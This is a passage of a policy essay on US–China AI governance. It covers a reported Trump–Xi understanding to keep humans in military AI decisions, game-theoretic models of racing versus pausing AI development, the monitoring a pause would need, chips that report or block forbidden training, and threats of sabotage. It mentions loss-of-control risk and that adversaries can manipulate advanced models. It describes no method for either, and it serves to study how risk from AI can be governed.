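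Few of the experts VOA interviewed expected more than this in the near term. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) in The Epoch Times.

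The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had called on the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", but the quoted passage does not mention military decisions. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

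An unwritten understanding can still be self-enforcing, since no court would enforce a written one either. But both sides need to know what would count as breaking it. If the understanding is that a human must be "involved", a general who studies the evidence for an hour meets the requirement, but arguably so does a lieutenant who presses a button whenever the machine recommends firing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

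The understanding is most likely to hold for nuclear weapons. A government that lets AI decide on a launch might start a nuclear war by mistake, or because an enemy has tampered with the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced models. Most governments therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons whatever their rivals do. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might disagree, because an automated system could still retaliate after they died. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

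In conventional war, the side whose machines act without waiting for human decisions may win more battles. According to Liao, China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. In September, the United States announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. If speed is valuable enough, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies (T) is higher than the payoff when both comply (R), so each side is tempted to cheat.

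Retaliation would do little to remove this temptation. Limits on using a weapon often hold because the victim notices an attack and can respond in kind. But a country hit by a missile can't tell whether an officer or a computer chose the target. Computer logs might record this, but an army at war won't open its command systems to the enemy. Outside nuclear weapons, the understanding therefore depends mostly on how much each army distrusts its own machines, and that distrust may fade as the machines improve. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, which may be true of nuclear launches but is hard to believe of drones.

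### Safety standards

According to Frudd, Trump said after the November summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work together on them, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". A few days before the summit, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Access to markets can enforce a standard for AI products, as it does for airlines, but not for models a company uses only internally or a state uses only for its own defence. Compliance with a standard for those models would have to depend mostly on the parties' own fear of a disaster.

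*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives conditions under which such fear is enough to slow down two competing firms. Its model compares two ways of developing AI once the firms are level with each other and with safety research. They can race at full speed, or they can move only as fast as safety research does, which is called *pacing*. In the simplest version, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible as soon as AI gets ahead of safety research, and its yearly risk *h* is then constant. Let *G* be the yearly growth of each firm's profits when both race, and let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Both firms are better off pacing than racing if

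*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)*G*.

If profits grow at 20% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing slows growth to 10%. Pacing is worth this loss if racing carries a disaster risk of at least 10% a year. Below that risk, the game resembles a deadlock, because both firms would rather race. As the risk rises, pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing, and at a high enough risk, racing stops being one. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about the harm to others would slow down at a lower risk.

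Each firm can also see how far the other has got. If firms could hide new models until release, one that broke the arrangement could build a bigger lead before its rival responded, and pacing would be harder to sustain. AI companies already use new models internally before releasing them, so a requirement to disclose internal models could help sustain other safety rules. The results are about profit-maximising firms. The paper suggests that the results may also apply to the United States and China, but a government has more than profits to gain from a lead.

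### How much monitoring a pause needs

A country that cheats during a pause in AI development may gain a lead instead of a few months' profits. Gan models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both promise to stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, and either could secretly break the promise.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control over AI is worth another 4, or 2 to each if they share it. Continuing to develop AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the benefits, but these amounts are still subtracted.

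| One country's situation | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances alone (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (R) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance (P) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses alone (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring. If a country cheats, suppose inspectors would discover it at an average rate of *m* findings a month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window of *w* months. The other country then resumes development, and the cheat gets P. If the finding comes too late, the cheat gets T. The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and each country does at least as well by complying when

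*m* ≥ ln((T − P)/(R − P))/*w*.

The logarithm here is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, monitoring has to produce at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then discover only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough, because a cheat who gets away with it gains 0.7 while one who is caught loses 1.5. (The result is the breakout condition from the missile example, with T as the prize.)

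The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months.

At the start, the countries need less monitoring than they are willing to pay for. But the window for responding to a breakout shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. The table shows the response window when the country that is behind breaks out.

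| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring must find a cheat within (average) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. At month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, racing is as good for each country as an agreement with enough inspectors to deter cheating. After that, including at month 24, enough inspectors would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

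### What the date depends on

The date of 18.9 months is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Changing the other inputs also moves the date a good deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
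| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The last row suggests that a pause between close rivals would be hard to sustain. In the main example, the country behind makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. This gets harder as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. A country with as many chips as the leader depends on its own research and needs only 4.4 months, which makes the response window too short from the first day.

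Gan assumes that computing power will keep growing, but a treaty could limit that growth too. If neither country could add chips during the pause, a late breakout would be no faster than an early one, and the window would stay at 12 months. Both countries would also have to give up the commercial uses of those extra chips, unless inspectors could check what each chip was being used for.

Monitoring only just strong enough to deter a breakout would not stop most breakouts that happened anyway. A country that cheated, perhaps because it valued control more than its rival had assumed, would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need to produce 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. A government that isn't sure what its rival wants may therefore not be satisfied with monitoring that should, in theory,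 be enough to deter cheating.

Gan's model also doesn't explain how a pause would start. Even with good monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so each country still has to expect the other to comply. The model includes the money and staff that monitoring requires, but not the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk would lower the limit on monitoring and bring the date forward, or rule out the pause altogether. The model also leaves out false alarms.

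The threat to resume development also has to be believable, and it may not be if the race both countries want to avoid is too dangerous. In the example, the threat is believable because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. But the model is built around a scenario in which a race would be far more dangerous, with an 80% risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, the leading country would rather let its rival get ahead than join such a race. The two countries are then in a game of chicken, and because the rival has no reason to fear being caught, no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4.

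### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed a much longer pause. In its Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Researchers also have to work openly.

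Five years is more than three times as long as the longest possible pause in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough because the pause in the example starts at an earlier stage of development, when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems but does not yet surpass scientists in every field. Plan A would also give the two countries six years after the agreement, before the pause begins, to make inspection cheaper and more reliable. Gan's results suggest that these improvements could lengthen the possible pause by many months.

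Open research should make secret work easier to notice. But if each country can read the other's results, the one behind may catch up before the pause begins, and Gan finds that a pause between equals is harder to hold. The pause could last until month 12.4 if a country needed a lead worth 12 months of full-speed development to gain a decisive advantage, but it could not hold at all if six months were enough.

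### If neither side wants to cheat

Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a stag hunt, expect a ban on superintelligence to need much less than this, and probably no enforcement. They reject the idea that a treaty requires a readiness to bomb data centres. But they also write that the prospect of war between rivals may be "enforcement enough", and that prospect is a threat of retaliation even if no treaty mentions it.

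Katzke and Futerman are also more optimistic about inspections. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Because it would be separate from the AI that businesses and armies already use, inspectors could examine it without learning much else. They suggest that states keep the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military AI. They acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable.

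The two papers differ mainly on how tempting it is to cheat. If a country that advances alone in Gan's example faces a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, the payoff from cheating (T) falls from 3.2 to 2.7, and the shortest response window at which the pause can hold falls from 6.9 months to 2.3. At a risk of 34%, T falls to 2.5, the same as the payoff from mutual compliance (R). Above 34%, the game is a stag hunt, and neither country would gain by cheating while the other complied, even if nobody were watching. Inspectors would then only have to reassure each side that the other was complying.

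Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on governments wanting only security, but American officials' remarks suggest that their current government also wants to win. On the day Trump announced the guardrails, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead. Politicians may say such things in public while fearing an accident in private.

Fear of losing could undermine an agreement even if neither side wanted to win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable. Such officials may sincerely prefer a ban but still race at the first sign that their rival is cheating.

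### Chips that report or refuse

Cheaper monitoring lengthens the pause in Gan's example, and better hardware might make monitoring cheaper. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in security processor in *Part III*, the last of three reports on the idea. In one type of agreement, the processor gives other countries verifiable information about how the chip has been used. In another, it blocks forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size without a safety check, and no country can change the rules alone.

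Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a country would break such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1, winning the race is worth V, and losing is worth 0. If *q* is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and *z* is the chance that the first to break the deal wins if there isn't one, each country does better to comply when

V(1 − *q*)*z* < 1.

They consider it reasonable to set V at 1.5 and *q* at 10%. The agreement then holds as long as *z* is below 74%. If the chips reveal a breach almost at once, the other country can respond before the cheat has built up much of a lead, and *z* stays near 50%. The result is sensitive to V, however. If winning is worth 2, the limit on *z* falls to 56%, and a small head start is enough to break the agreement. (Aarne and Petrie also write that the agreement holds whatever *z* is once *q* exceeds 1/V. Their own formula gives 1 − 1/V. With V at 4,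 that is a risk of 75% instead of 25%.)

The model also shows why a leading country may refuse to sign. With V at 1.5 and *q* at 10%, a country that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the agreement offers. The trailing country could offer concessions to persuade it to sign. The model may also overstate the agreement's stability because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which makes racing somewhat less frightening.

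Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report forbidden work may be safer than chips that block it. If one country secretly finds a way to unlock its blocking chips, its rivals are still restricted by their own chips and may need a long time to get around the restrictions, so *z* rises. With chips that only report, everyone can respond as soon as the breach is known. The disadvantage is that all the countries have unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

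Chips that block forbidden work are close to an outside enforcer, since they make a country comply even when it doesn't want to. But countries still have to install them and leave them in place. A country with its own chip factories could gradually replace them with ordinary ones, and the other countries would have to respond themselves. Chips that only report how they are used are a form of verification, so an agreement based on them is still self-enforcing.

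Either type would require rivals to trust the same piece of hardware. Governments have reason to be suspicious, since the US National Security Agency has long been suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could design one of two security processors, with the chip shutting down if the processors disagree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1,000 chips were compromised, testing one in every thousand chips would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. The parties would still need to account for existing powerful chips that lack these processors.

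Hardware could also reduce the security risk of inspections. A chip could confirm that it had not been used to train a banned model, without revealing what it had been used for. Aarne and Petrie hope that such chips could eventually verify that autonomous weapons are set up only for defence, though they call this one of their most speculative ideas.

### The threat of sabotage

A country that catches its rival cheating could also attack the rival's data centres instead of joining the race. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project have both outlined how the threat of such an attack might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The agreement would still be self-enforcing, because the parties would carry out the threat themselves. The threat would also apply to countries that never signed, so a country could not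 escape it by staying out of the treaty.

Sabotage makes getting caught worse. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows, and inspectors have to catch 32% of breakouts in time. If sabotage left it with 0, they would have to catch only 0.7/3.2, or 22%. Sabotage could also help when a race is so dangerous that nobody believes a threat to join one.

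But a threat to attack another nuclear power also has to be believable. Suppose a successful attack would restore the pause, worth 2.5 to the attacker, while a war would be worth −10. Attacking is then better than racing only if the chance of war is below 12%. Katzke and Futerman think a government might take the risk, because neither side would want a limited attack on data centres to turn into a nuclear war. They discuss such attacks as one of the dangers of a race, but they also think the prospect of this kind of conflict may be enough to enforce a ban. A government that expected an attack could also hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make them harder to inspect.

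False alarms are a further problem. The firms in Green and Porter's model can resume their agreement after a false alarm, but countries would find this much harder if one of them had destroyed a data centre that turned out to be doing permitted work. Mistakes seem likely, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.
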